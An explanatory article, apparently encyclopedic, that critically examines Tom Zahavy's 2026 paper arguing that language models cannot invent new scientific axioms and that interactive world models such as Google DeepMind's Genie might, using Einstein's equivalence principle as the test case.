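# World models as Tom Zahavy's proposed route to AI-driven scientific revolutions

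## Zahavy's paper and its claim about language models

*LLMs can’t jump* (2026) is a position paper on scientific invention by Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Its one worked case is general relativity, Albert Einstein's theory of gravity as the curvature of space and time. Zahavy asks whether an AI system with the knowledge available to Einstein could have invented the theory. He argues that today's large language models (LLMs) could not, because they can work out what follows from a theory's founding assumptions but have no means of arriving at new ones. He suggests that world models, a different kind of AI system, might provide the means. His argument is historical and philosophical, and he presents no experiments.

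A language model is an AI system that learns mainly by guessing the next word of a passage, while an algorithm adjusts it to make later guesses slightly more accurate. Developers often train it further to reason through problems and use tools. A world model predicts how an environment will change, and those discussed here usually generate video. Some are interactive, so their predictions depend on an action chosen by a user or an AI agent. Lrytas' *Artėja DI revoliucija* (2026) relays an account by computer scientists Yunzhu Li and Manling Li, who define a world model mainly by its ability to predict how the surroundings change after a particular action.

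Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces the idea of a world model to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality in its head could try out alternatives before acting. 蒋 (2026), in *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell as saying that the term now stands for whatever current AI systems lack. Some researchers also apply it to a picture of the world that may form inside a language model, but they disagree about whether any language model has one. Quanta Magazine doubts that any does, citing a model whose directions around Manhattan went badly wrong once researchers blocked 1% of the streets. Zahavy uses the term for a separate system that simulates physical scenes consistently enough for an AI to experiment in them.

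### Versions and reception

Zahavy dated the paper 27 January 2026 and deposited it the next day in the PhilSci archive, a preprint repository for the philosophy of science. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) lists it among its 2026 papers as *Position: LLMs can't jump*. According to 爱范儿's *AI提不出下一个“王的猜想* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology outlet, the paper was presented there in July and received wide press attention only then, six months after the deposit. Atlantico's *DeepMind et l'abduction manquante* (2026) appeared on 28 July, and its headline attributed the view to Google DeepMind as a whole. Imperatrice (2026), in *« Les IA ne savent pas sauter »*, followed on 5 August and credited a researcher at Google, which is more accurate for a position paper with a single author.

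The conference abstract matches the January abstract word for word, but the body of the paper seems to have changed. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* describes two passages that the January text lacks. One draws a parallel with Archimedes, who according to legend discovered the principle of buoyancy when he felt the water rise around him in the bath. The other is more important because it narrows the claim. Zahavy distinguishes picking the most likely explanation from a set of known candidates, as a doctor matches symptoms to a disease, from inventing an explanation for which no words exist yet. He grants that language models can do the first. In January he wrote, without this qualification, that generative AI "lacks the mechanism" for proposing new explanations, and that sentence is still in the conference abstract. The abstract therefore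 makes a stronger claim than the one Zahavy now appears to defend.

It is unclear whether Zahavy is the paper's only author. One listing adds Oliver Nash as an author, but the January text lists only Zahavy and mentions Nash only in an author's note, as the colleague who supplied a detailed timeline of Einstein's work. In August, the copy on Zahavy's own website was still the January version.

### Experience, jump, axioms

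Zahavy takes his picture of discovery from a letter that Einstein wrote to his friend Maurice Solovine, with a diagram in it. The diagram starts from sense experience (E). A line, the jump (J), leads from there to a system of axioms (A), and from the axioms logic leads on to particular consequences (S), which scientists can check against experience again. An axiom in this usage is an unproved founding assumption of a theory. The one that matters most here is the equivalence principle: locally, uniform acceleration and a uniform gravitational field have the same physical effects. Everything after the axioms is logic. Nothing of the kind connects experience to the axioms, hence Einstein's separate word for that step. (The version of the diagram that Zahavy prints is an AI-generated reconstruction with garbled symbols where the axioms should stand, an irony he points out himself.)

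Zahavy borrows a scheme from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce to describe what kind of reasoning the jump is. The scheme has three elements (a rule, a case and a result) and classifies an inference by which of them the reasoner already has. For example, the rule could be that rain wets grass, the case that it rained last night, and the result that the lawn is wet this morning.

| Inference | Starts from | Arrives at | The lawn |
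|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | rule and case | result | Rain wets grass, and it rained, so the lawn is wet. |
| Induction | cases and results | rule | After many rainy nights the lawn was wet, so rain wets grass. |
| Abduction | rule and result | case | The lawn is wet, and rain wets grass, so it probably rained. |

Deduction alone guarantees its conclusion. The abductive conclusion could easily be false, since a sprinkler would leave the lawn in the same state.

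In the table, abduction ends in a case. Zahavy's definition also allows it to end in "a new Rule", and his argument depends on this addition. Suppose the lawn is wet after a clear night, nobody owns a sprinkler, and nobody has ever heard of dew. No case under a known rule explains the wet lawn, so somebody has to come up with a new rule, that air can give up water to cold grass. Einstein's jump was of this sort. This kind of abduction is harder to tell apart from induction than the scheme suggests, because both end in a rule. Zahavy distinguishes them by the amount of evidence, since induction accumulates instances whereas abduction may start from a single surprising phenomenon.

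### No error to learn from

Zahavy argues against language models by elimination, starting with induction. To reach general relativity by induction, Einstein would have needed observations to generalize from. Zahavy, relying on the philosopher of science John Norton for the history, finds almost none.

Newton's theory of gravity was in excellent health when Einstein began to think about replacing it in 1907. Its most curious feature had passed every test. A body's inertial mass, *m*ᵢ, measures how strongly it resists acceleration; its gravitational mass, *m*g, measures how strongly gravity pulls on it. For a falling body with acceleration *a*, in a field of strength *g*,

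*m*ᵢ *a* = *m*g *g*

and so all bodies fall alike, with *a* = *g*, provided that the two masses are equal. Newton confirmed the equality with pendulums to one part in a thousand. By Zahavy's account Laplace improved this to one part in ten million, and Eötvös to one part in a billion.

Astronomers knew of a single anomaly, a tiny unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit. They kept Newton's theory and supposed that an unseen planet, which they called Vulcan, was circling close to the Sun and disturbing Mercury.

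A learning machine typically improves by reducing its error, the gap between its predictions and the observations. The slope of that error, called the gradient, determines the direction of each adjustment. A machine in the astronomers' place that had learned Newton's theory would have had an error close to zero, and so no gradient leading towards a new account of space and time. It could have explained the small remaining error in Mercury's orbit as the astronomers did, by adding a planet. Nobody had yet made the observations that later confirmed general relativity, such as Arthur Eddington's measurement of starlight bending near the Sun.

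This describes 1907 well but fits 1915 less well, because the anomaly in Mercury's orbit helped end Einstein's search even though it did not start it. By Zahavy's own account, Einstein knew by the summer of 1915 that his draft theory failed to account for the orbit, and this was one of his reasons for abandoning it. On 18 November he announced that his revised equations gave the right figure.

A further difficulty is that a language model learns from text. A model fitted to the positions of planets would indeed have had little error to correct, but physicists of the period wrote of a dissatisfaction with Newtonian mechanics that did not come from astronomical observations: gravity worked by action at a distance, while electromagnetism, since Maxwell, worked through continuous fields. Zahavy himself says that this conceptual inconsistency prompted Einstein's work. He even finds it plausible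 that an AI system built to search the scientific literature for contradictions could notice that the constant speed of light in Maxwell's equations is incompatible with Newton's absolute time, much as software finds a bug in code. But he replies that finding the contradiction is different from resolving it.

### Why logic cannot supply the axioms

Zahavy says deduction could not have produced the fix, because deduction only derives consequences from axioms it has been given. A system could reason flawlessly from the equivalence principle to the orbit of Mercury, but it would still have to get the equivalence principle some other way.

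This is correct as a point of logic, and close to true by definition. But people also find premises in other ways, including analogy, so it does not follow that only some special faculty can supply them. Zahavy's treatment of analogy is odd. An early step towards general relativity was to look for a field theory of gravity modelled on Maxwell's equations. He expects a language model to struggle to come up with that idea, because the observations did not require it, yet he classes the task itself as "fundamentally a deduction". Deduction, as he defines it, guarantees its conclusion, whereas imitating Maxwell guarantees nothing and looks much more like guessing a new premise. If so, at least one step that he places within reach of symbol-processing machines belongs with those he places beyond them, and the distinction is less sharp than he needs it to be.

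### Discovery as compression

Zahavy most wants to displace the view of the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who argued in 2008 that discovery is a form of data compression. For example, a record of a planet's positions over a century fills many pages, but a law of motion and a few starting values can reproduce it in a few lines. As Zahavy presents this view, discovering something means finding the short program behind the long record, and the joy of discovery is the rate at which observations become simpler to the observer. The approach has worked where data are plentiful. Zahavy mentions Hayden Schaeffer's recovery of differential equations from data in 2017, and the "AI Physicist" of Tailin Wu and Max Tegmark, which rediscovered conservation laws from simulated trajectories in 2019.

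Zahavy first responds by repeating the argument from the missing error signal. Einstein had no large body of unexplained data to compress, so his work cannot have been compression.

Zahavy anticipates a subtler defense of Schmidhuber, that perhaps Einstein was compressing the theory rather than the data by bringing inertia and gravity under one principle. This standard is called minimum description length, and it favors the theory that gives the smallest total when its own length is added to the length of the data encoded with its help. Zahavy replies that this kind of simplicity shows only in retrospect. Einstein tried and discarded candidate tensors (the many-component quantities in which the theory's equations are written) and wrong equations, and his draft theory of 1913 consisted of ten complicated equations with no clear geometric meaning. Non-Euclidean geometry initially made the theory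 longer, and only later made it shorter. A machine that sought compression would probably have kept Newton's theory and added one extra planet, which would have lengthened the description only slightly.

This counts against any search method that requires a shorter description at every step. It is a particular problem for Schmidhuber's version, which rewards the rate of progress, because Einstein would have earned no reward for years. It does not count against the more modest idea that we recognise the right theory by its brevity once somebody has proposed it. It also does not address the equality of inertial and gravitational mass, which in Newton's theory is an unexplained coincidence, confirmed to one part in a billion. Einstein said that his idea immediately gave this "peculiar" law a deep physical meaning. Such an exact coincidence is a redundancy in the theory, and a compressor could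 in principle have tried to remove it without any error signal.

### What Zahavy concedes

On the deductive side Zahavy gives language models a great deal. One that started from Einstein's physical assumptions, he writes, could plausibly derive general relativity. It might even have been quicker about it. In 1912 and 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann already had the right object in hand, the Riemann curvature tensor, which measures how spacetime curves. They dropped it because they believed, wrongly, that equations built on it would not reduce to Newton's law where gravity is weak and static. The fault lay in an assumption they had made about static fields, and it took two years to find. Zahavy thinks that current systems could in theory detect such an error by trying out different subsets of the assumptions. The equations that Einstein finally presented on 25 November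 1915 were

*R*ᵢₖ − ½ *g*ᵢₖ*R* = −κ*T*ᵢₖ

with the curvature of spacetime on the left and matter and energy on the right.

In January the evidence for this concession came mostly from competition mathematics. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, had reached silver-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems in 2024, and several systems had reached gold by 2025. By the end of July 爱范儿 could cite a three-page proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, open for about half a century, by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, and a short counterexample to the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture, which Anthropic's Fable 5 had helped mathematicians find. These results seem to support the concession, and they make Zahavy's aside that models which struggle with basic arithmetic can hardly invent new physics outdated. They don't affect his main claim, because the models were working on conjectures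 that others had already stated. Zahavy stresses that Einstein had no theorem to prove and was instead trying to build a predictive model of reality.

The size of the concession depends on what "Einstein's assumptions" include. Zahavy lists seven. They include the equivalence principle and the demand that the laws of physics hold in every frame of reference, even accelerated ones. But the list also specifies what must act as the source of gravity (the stress-energy tensor, *T*ᵢₖ above) and the general form of the equation, which has to extend the Newtonian relation between gravitational potential and the density of matter. Anyone who starts with all seven is already close to the answer. Some of the seven are also not jumps. Zahavy himself says that Einstein deduced from *E* = *mc*² and the equality of the two masses that the energy of a gravitational field itself produces gravity. If we exclude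 whatever a capable reasoner could have deduced or borrowed, the case against language models rests on very few items, above all the equivalence principle, which Einstein reached by imagining an observer in free fall from the roof of a house.

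## What a world model is supposed to add

Zahavy begins his case for world models with the thought that led Einstein to the equivalence principle. In 1907 Einstein was finishing a review article on relativity and wanted to extend the theory from steady to accelerated motion. He realized that for a person falling freely from the roof of a house, there is no gravitational field, at least close by. If the person lets go of a hammer, it stays beside him, so he can treat himself as being at rest.

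In the elevator thought experiment, a physicist stands in a closed cabin in deep space, far from any source of gravity, while the cabin accelerates steadily in the direction of its ceiling. He lets go of a lead ball and a wooden ball. No force acts on either, so both keep the velocity they had when he released them, while the floor accelerates toward them. To the physicist, the balls seem to fall side by side.

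Let *x* be the height of a ball for an outside observer who moves along with the cabin at the moment of release but does not accelerate, and let *x′* be its height above the cabin floor. If the cabin accelerates at *a*, the floor rises by ½*at*² in time *t*, and so, counting both heights from the floor's position at release,

*x′* = *x* − ½*at*²

For the outside observer the ball stays where it is. Relative to the floor it therefore accelerates downwards at *a*, and its mass appears nowhere. In a cabin standing on the Earth the same ball accelerates downwards at (*m*g/*m*ᵢ)*g*, which is the same for lead and wood only because the two kinds of mass are equal. If *a* equals *g*, the physicist cannot tell by dropping things which cabin he is in. Einstein went further and proposed that no experiment inside the cabin could tell him. (The cabin has to be small. Two balls released far apart on the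 Earth drift slightly towards each other, because each falls towards the planet's center, and in the accelerating cabin they do not.)

The thought experiment depends on the measured equality of inertial and gravitational mass. Had lead fallen slightly faster than wood on the Earth, the physicist could have told which cabin he was in by dropping a ball of each. In the imagined cabin in deep space, the balls would still have fallen together, since that follows from the algebra and not from gravity. Einstein could therefore learn something about gravity from the simulation only by combining it with a fact that Newton and Eötvös had established by experiment, although Zahavy writes that Einstein established his premises "solely through internal simulation".

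### Imagining an observation, then explaining it

Zahavy divides the thought experiment into two stages. Simulation produces an imagined observation, and abduction then explains it. Here the observation is that everything in the accelerating cabin falls at the same rate, and the explanation is that the cabin contains a real gravitational field.

Zahavy compares the simulation stage to test-time reinforcement learning, in which an AI system that is stuck on a problem invents variations of it and learns to solve them. He helped apply the technique to a chess position devised by the physicist Roger Penrose, and AlphaProof used it on Olympiad problems. In chess and mathematics, fixed rules determine what counts as a variation, but Einstein was varying a physical situation whose rules he was still trying to find.

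Zahavy's example of the explanation stage is ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees two to five pairs of grids and has to infer the hidden rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other. There are too few examples for statistics and no instructions to deduce from, so he counts the solution as an abductive leap. This is in tension with his claim that language models are "structurally incapable" of that leap, because by his classification a language model that solves such puzzles is already carrying out the explanation stage on a small scale. It must then lack either the simulation or whatever separates a rule about grids from a law of physics.

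One experiment bears on this question. The independent researcher Michael Hla trained a language model only on text from before 1900, then described the elevator thought experiment to it in words so that it did not have to come up with the scene. According to Science and Technology Daily's *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (2026), the model mostly failed and tended to imitate the phrasing of its historical texts. That would suggest that the difficulty lies in the explanation, where a simulator would less obviously help. But the failure of one model with such restricted training is weak evidence about stronger models.

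Zahavy says the difficulty was that Newtonian physics offered "no satisfying explanation" of the imagined observation, and that there were no words for a better one. He quotes Einstein as saying that language seemed to play no role in his thinking. Zahavy says Einstein relied instead on a physical prior, a belief drawn from bodily experience: acceleration in the cabin would feel just like remembered gravity, so they must be the same thing.

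The claim about Newtonian physics is hard to accept as it stands, because Newtonian mechanics completely explains the accelerating cabin, and the algebra above is Newtonian. But it leaves a coincidence unexplained. The balls fall together in both cabins, in the accelerating one because the floor catches up with them, and in the other because two apparently unrelated kinds of mass happen to be equal. Einstein's surprise came from comparing two explanations he already had. A simulation can show the two scenes side by side, but somebody still has to find it odd that they match.

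### How far Zahavy stretches Magnani's term

Zahavy calls this way of thinking manipulative abduction, a term from Lorenzo Magnani, a philosopher at the University of Pavia. Magnani (2001), in *Thinking through Doing*, says that it happens "when we are thinking through doing", and contrasts it with theoretical abduction, an internal process of reasoning. His examples involve handling things, such as a child shaking a birthday present to guess what is in it (Magnani, 2001, *Conjectures and Manipulations*). The shaking produces sounds and movements that depend on the contents, which gives the child information that was not available before. Magnani (2003), in *Epistemic Mediators and Manipulative Abduction in Model-Based Reasoning*, calls the external objects that help people think in this way "epistemic mediators", and includes Galileo's telescope among them. Dellantonio and Pastore (2025),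 in *Crafting Knowledge Through Manipulating the Environment*, also find that his account of manipulative abduction emphasizes external objects.

Einstein only imagined his elevator. *Conjectures and Manipulations* treats thought experiments as a common form of model-based reasoning, which Magnani counts as theoretical rather than manipulative when the models are internal. Zahavy, citing Magnani's later book from 2009, applies the term "manipulative abduction" to "active interaction with mental models". This usage has some basis, since Magnani accepts that people can construct geometrical figures in imagination and says that manipulative abduction is usually model-based too. But it loses the contrast between internal and external that the term was meant to mark.

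A further stretch matters more for the argument. In the version of the paper that The Decoder describes, manipulative abduction is the harder kind of abduction, the invention of a cause that nobody yet has words for. Magnani has a different term for that. He calls abduction creative when it generates a new hypothesis and selective when it picks one from a stock of known hypotheses, and this distinction cuts across the one between handling things and thinking about them:

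| | By thought alone | By handling things |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting a known hypothesis | A doctor matches symptoms to a disease | A child shakes a present |
| Creating a new hypothesis | Einstein imagines the elevator | The first geometers draw and alter figures |

If creative abduction is the same thing as manipulative abduction, then invention requires something like bodily action by definition. Magnani's scheme leaves open whether invention requires such action, and Zahavy needs to show that it does.

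The term does fit the AI system he proposes. Genie produces an environment outside the agent that acts in it, whereas a world model in the usual sense, as Quanta Magazine describes it, is something an AI carries inside itself. That makes Genie an epistemic mediator, like a telescope. An AI experimenting in Genie would therefore be thinking through doing in a more literal sense than Einstein was, though Einstein managed without such an environment.

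### Meaning for symbols

Zahavy says that simulation would "ground" an AI's symbols, and he uses the word for several different benefits. The most familiar is giving symbols meaning. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described the symbol grounding problem, which he compared to trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition leads to more characters, never to the things they refer to. Harnad concluded that some symbols must get their meaning from a connection to perception, and that the rest can be built from those. For example, someone who can already recognize horses and stripes can recognize a zebra after being told that it is a horse with stripes.

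Zahavy calls language models "high-dimensional 'Chinese Rooms'", after a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. In it, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers written questions in Chinese by using a rulebook to look up what to do with each character. The answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet the person understands none of them. Searle held that a computer running a program doesn't understand its answers either.

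Zahavy cites Harnad for the phrase rather than Searle, and Harnad's argument suits his purposes better. Searle's argument applies to every program, including one that generates video. He considered the suggestion of connecting the Chinese room to cameras and motors, and replied that the person inside would only receive more symbols to look up. If Searle is right, a world model understands falling no better than a language model does. Harnad's argument leaves room for a sensory remedy, but it is not obvious that Genie would qualify. Its apples come from recordings of apples, which connect it to real ones indirectly, as a written description also would.

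Luciano Floridi and co-authors offered a different answer in 2025, before Zahavy's paper. According to the summary in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026), they argue that a language model does not solve the grounding problem and may not have to, because it works with symbols that people have already grounded. Physicists who had dropped weights and felt lifts start to move wrote down what they learned, and a model trained on their writing inherits the connections between their words. Floridi and his co-authors do not conclude that language models can invent theories, and in another 2025 paper they credit the models with only an "abductive appearance", because the training text already contains people's explanations. But if they are right about inherited grounding, a language model's trouble with new hypotheses does not come from lacking a body. Balani and Panda add that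 sensory input would not by itself explain how a system forms its own concepts.

The equivalence principle is a good test of how much depends on meaning, because it contains no new words. Physicists in 1907 already talked about uniform acceleration and gravitational fields. The new claim was that their effects are locally the same, which combines old terms much as "a horse with stripes" does. Curved spacetime was a much stranger concept, but Einstein got it from the mathematics of curvature, and nobody has felt it. Zahavy shows that language models lack a direct connection between words and things, but not that this stops them from asserting the equivalence principle.

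### The ability to intervene

Zahavy's case for world models is stronger on intervention. He rejects video generators such as Google's Veo, even though their output often looks physically right. He says Veo shows an apple falling because unsupported objects usually fall in its training videos, and that it has no model of gravity. Veo also provides no way to act on the scene. Genie accepts actions and generates what happens next, which he regards as a precondition for thinking by doing.

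Zahavy's example is cutting the elevator cable. "An AI cannot merely watch a video of an elevator", he writes; it has to be able to take control of the simulation. Citing the computer scientist Judea Pearl, he calls this a counterfactual intervention, which means changing one thing to see how the outcome would differ. Suppose the cabin hangs above the Earth and the physicist inside is standing on a bathroom scale. The AI needs an action that cuts the cable, which is rather different from steering a character through a landscape. The simulator then has to make the cabin, the physicist and the ball in his hand accelerate together, so that the scale drops to zero and the ball floats when he lets go. Everything else has to stay the same so that the AI can attribute the difference to the cut.

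Zahavy's elevator is in deep space, but it would be worth simulating a cut cable both there and above a planet. Above a planet, cutting the cable makes the cabin fall. In deep space, if the cable was pulling the cabin along, cutting it ends the acceleration and the cabin coasts. The scene inside is the same in both cases. An AI that ran both simulations and compared them would have evidence for the equivalence principle, at least for dropped objects.

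None of this works if the simulator itself makes mistakes, so Zahavy hopes that future versions of Genie will operate "on a consistent latent physics manifold rather than just pixels". He does not define the phrase, but its parts have standard meanings. A latent variable is one that a model uses internally but does not output. A manifold is a smooth space, here the space of physically possible states. A single high-definition frame contains millions of numbers, whereas the position and velocity of a ball take six. Nearly all arrangements of pixels correspond to no physical scene, and those that do form a thin surface within the space of all possible images. A model that worked on this surface would track the ball's position and velocity, then draw the picture from them. Consistency would mean that the same state always leads to the same outcome, and that objects do not change merely because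 they are out of view.

Current systems fall short of this. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) advertises "advanced physics" for the version that Google DeepMind released in October 2026. But *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) says Google acknowledges that objects and visual details can drift over time. In an elevator experiment, a ball that drifted because of such an error would look just like one that drifted for a physical reason.

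Zahavy's argument also leaves two gaps. First, he faults Veo for reproducing the most common continuation, but Genie learns from recorded video as well, and its response to an action may just be the most common continuation after that action. Being able to intervene changes which questions an AI can investigate, but it does not make the answers any less statistical. Second, language models can already intervene in simulations by writing and running code. One could program the elevator in a few lines, cut the cable and read off the result. Zahavy does not explain why generated video would do more for invention than such a program.

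### New observations

Perhaps video provides something closer to experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* lends this some support. It distinguishes thought experiments from counterfactual reasoning in general because they seem to require a "palpable element", an impression of seeing or feeling something, though not literally. Zahavy claims that such experience can stand in for missing data. Einstein had almost no observations to generalize from, so he imagined one, and a world model would be a "synthetic laboratory" in which an AI could do the same.

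*Einstein World Models* (2026) proposes a design based on a related idea. A language model could call up a short simulated scene at a few points while it reasons, much as language models now search the web or run code. The inspiration is again Einstein, who as a young man imagined chasing a beam of light.

*Model-based abductive cognition* (2024) treats thought experiments, whose observations are imagined, as a form of abduction. It holds that they usually add a little to their author's knowledge but partly preserve the author's ignorance. They yield knowledge and nothing else only in "fortunate and exceptional instances", and the paper's example is Galileo. Einstein's elevator may well be another, but Zahavy would still need to say what distinguishes the exceptions, because an AI with a simulator could produce millions of imagined observations.

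Zahavy's own argument about the missing error signal is a problem for this proposal, because a simulated elevator would not have supplied that signal. The balls would fall just as Newton's theory predicts, so the error would still be zero. A system would need some other reason to treat the scene as worth explaining, and generating more scenes does not provide one.

### A prior that narrows the search

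Zahavy's candidate for that something is the physical prior. Einstein, he writes, used the sensation of gravity "to prune the search space of possible axioms". The idea is easiest to see in Bayes' rule, which Zahavy does not use. For two rival sets of axioms, *A*₁ and *A*₂, and an observation *E*,

P(*A*₁ | *E*) / P(*A*₂ | *E*) = [P(*E* | *A*₁) / P(*E* | *A*₂)] × [P(*A*₁) / P(*A*₂)]

The left side shows how the rivals compare after the observation, and the last factor shows how they compared before it. Let *A*₁ include the equivalence principle, let *A*₂ be Newton's theory with the two masses equal by coincidence, and let *E* be the balls falling together in both cabins. Both theories predict *E* with certainty, so the middle factor is 1 and the observation favors neither. Any preference for the equivalence principle at this point has to come from the prior. Such a prior is the benefit that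 would have made the difference for Einstein, among those Zahavy groups under grounding.

Genie is least able to provide the sensation in Zahavy's account, the feeling of weight, because Genie 4 generates pictures and sound. A person standing in either cabin feels the floor press against his feet, but a video of him doesn't show that pressure. A future model could perhaps include forces on a simulated body. Even then, the resemblance between the two sensations would need other support, because bodily experience is not a reliable guide to physics. Stones fall faster than leaves, and for centuries people took this as evidence that heavy things fall faster in general.

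At the end of his discussion, Zahavy broadens the idea of a prior to include Kepler's Neoplatonic belief that the Sun belongs at the center and the "objective anger" behind Marx's analysis of capital. To automate invention, he suggests, we may need systems that "hold strong beliefs or priors" about how the world should be structured and use simulation to test them. This concession is sensible, but it changes the role of the simulator. In the elevator story, the hypothesis comes from the simulation. Kepler already had his conviction, and a simulator could only have helped him check it. If new axioms come from strong beliefs, an AI needs a source of those beliefs, and Zahavy does not say what that would be or why a language model could not have one.

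### From simulation to axioms

An AI with a consistent simulator, the ability to cut the cable, and a prior that makes it suspicious of coincidences would still have to get from a scene with floating balls to a statement that can serve as a premise in a derivation. In the abstract of *Position*, Zahavy identifies "the translation of simulation into formal axioms" as the critical bottleneck. The remedy he proposes in the same sentence is a better simulation, which improves the input but doesn't do the translation. He hopes that world models will turn the jump "from a mystical insight into a reproducible algorithmic process", but he does not even outline an algorithm.

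In the elevator example, an algorithm would have to pick out the balls' acceleration as the quantity that matters and notice that it does not depend on what they are made of. It would also have to treat the match between the cabins as a law, even though Newton's theory already accommodates it as a coincidence, and then extend that law beyond anything the simulation shows.

Light makes this last step especially hard. Suppose the simulator uses the physics of 1907, in which light travels in straight lines, unaffected by gravity. A beam enters the accelerating cabin through one wall and hits the opposite wall slightly lower down, because the cabin has risen in the meantime. In the cabin standing on the Earth, the beam goes straight across. The physicist could tell the cabins apart with good enough instruments, so in the simulation the equivalence principle is false. Einstein kept the principle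 and concluded that gravity bends light, but an AI using this simulator would have to reject its results to reach the same conclusion.

Einstein already had the principle, but in 1912 he was still struggling to turn it into a rigorous theory and needed Grossmann's help with the mathematics.

ARCHIMEDES, a program the computer scientist Robert Lindsay described in the 1990s, is a small-scale precedent for Zahavy's proposal. It represented a geometrical figure both as an array of pixels and as a list of statements. Magnani explains that it could verify a demonstration of Pythagoras' theorem by moving and rotating parts of the figure and recording what changed. But a drawing shows only one triangle, so to generalize to all right triangles the program relied on knowledge from outside the diagram, such as a method for dividing a problem into cases and checking a representative of each. Magnani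 concludes that generalization cannot come from the diagrams alone. ARCHIMEDES also had an easier task than Zahavy's proposed system would, because it worked in a geometry whose axioms people had settled long before.

The theory of manipulative abduction does not fill the gap either. Magnani wrote in 2001 that "we still know very little" about what governs it. More recent work on Zahavy's question mostly leaves the same gap. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) divides the jump into four steps and tests language models on two of them, which cover whether a model can give up its usual answer when the stated constraints rule it out. Several models can, but how a model might come up with the constraints itself remains open. In the design of *Einstein World Models*, the simulated scene goes back to the language model, which has to interpret it. If Zahavy's system had the same structure,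 the language model would have to write down the axioms, which he says it cannot do. Gradient Flow's *What Comes After Language Models* calls his proposal "a research hypothesis, not a proven recipe". That seems fair, though he has not yet offered much that could be tested about the translation step.

### Physics and other subjects

Zahavy limits the proposal to the physical sciences, "where the object of study is external material reality". That makes Marx an odd example, but the limit is reasonable, since a simulator of falling objects would be little help to a number theorist. But he applies his diagnosis to every discipline, saying that the jump is always necessary and only the kind of simulation varies. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) takes up this point to ask what other routes mathematicians have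 to new ideas. For mathematics, Zahavy suggests running simulations in "the abstract landscape of formal systems".

But language models already work in that landscape, which consists of symbols. If exploring a formal system can count as experience for a mathematician, Zahavy needs to explain why a physicist could not gain experience by exploring the equations of Newton and Maxwell, which already contradicted each other on paper in 1907.

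## Google DeepMind's world models and their purposes

Zahavy's example of an interactive world model is Genie, a series from Google DeepMind. He cites only the first version, from February 2024, which turned a picture into a playable two-dimensional video game. The company had announced two more versions before he finished his paper, and it released a fourth in October 2026. The generated worlds became far more realistic with later versions. Google's purposes for them stayed fairly consistent, and its announcements do not mention inventing scientific theories.

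### How the first Genie learned to respond to actions

To learn what actions do, a model normally needs recordings that label every action, such as the player pressing "left" just before the character moves. Internet videos rarely have these labels. In *Genie*, Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024) showed how a model can learn the actions from the images alone. They collected 55 million sixteen-second clips of platform games, in which a character runs and jumps through a landscape, and kept 6.8 million of them, or about 30,000 hours. They then trained three neural networks on these clips.

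The video tokenizer has 200 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It divides each frame into small patches and replaces each patch with one of 1,024 codes. A decoder can turn the codes back into a picture.

The latent action model, with 300 million parameters, discovers the actions. During training its encoder receives the frames so far, *x*₁ to *x*ₜ, together with the frame that comes next, and has to sum up the change by choosing one action code *a*ₜ out of eight. Its decoder must then predict the next frame without access to it:

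*a*ₜ = encoder(*x*₁, …, *x*ₜ, *x*ₜ₊₁)

predicted *x*ₜ₊₁ = decoder(*x*₁, …, *x*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

One choice out of eight carries only three bits of information, far too little to describe a picture. The encoder therefore does best by using the code for whatever the decoder can't predict from the earlier frames. In a platform game, that is mostly the player's decision. The decoder can predict how a jump will continue, but not that the player is about to turn left.

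The dynamics model is by far the largest of the networks, at 10.1 billion parameters. It predicts the picture codes of the next frame from those of the past frames and an action code. In training, the researchers hid between half and all of the codes at random and had the model fill them in.

After training, Bruce and colleagues discarded the latent action model except for its eight codes. A player supplies a starting picture, picks a number from 0 to 7, gets the next frame, and picks again. At first the player does not know what the numbers do, but each has the same effect from one picture to the next. Bruce and colleagues compare this to learning the buttons on a new controller. They also trained a smaller version on videos of robot arms, again without any record of the commands. Its codes consistently moved the arm in particular directions, such as up, down or left.

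Zahavy calls action control a "fundamental shift", but an action code in this design only labels a difference between frames. The method cannot distinguish changes caused by someone's actions from other changes. In the game videos, the player causes most of the unpredictable changes, so the codes mostly match the player's actions. If the training videos showed elevator cables snapping, the model could assign a code to the fall whether or not anyone had cut the cable. With only eight codes, it would also have little room to represent unusual interventions.

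The design also complicates Zahavy's hope for a simulator that operates on a latent physics manifold "rather than just pixels". The first Genie's dynamics model already predicts compressed codes, but these describe image patches, and training does not require any of them to represent a velocity or a mass.

Compression can even remove information about motion, as one of the experiments suggests. The researchers generated a frame twice, once with the action that the model had inferred from the real video and once with a random action, and compared both with the real frame *x*ₜ:

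ΔPSNR = PSNR(*x*ₜ, frame with inferred action) − PSNR(*x*ₜ, frame with random action)

PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, measures how closely two images match. If the buttons did nothing, the difference in PSNR would be about zero. For game videos, it was 1.91 when the action model worked from raw frames, but only 1.33 when it worked from the tokenizer's codes. Bruce and colleagues suspect that the tokenizer discarded some information about movement.

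The researchers wanted to use Genie to train AI agents. As a first test, they took videos of an expert playing CoinRun, a platform game that Genie had almost certainly never encountered, and used the action model to label each step. An agent trained to imitate these labels needed only 200 examples with the real button presses to match an agent trained entirely on the real actions. But the first Genie was very limited as a place to experiment. It produced about one frame per second and could take only sixteen frames into account, or 1.6 seconds of play at the speed of the training videos. The researchers warned that it could "hallucinate unrealistic futures".

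### From platform games to realistic worlds

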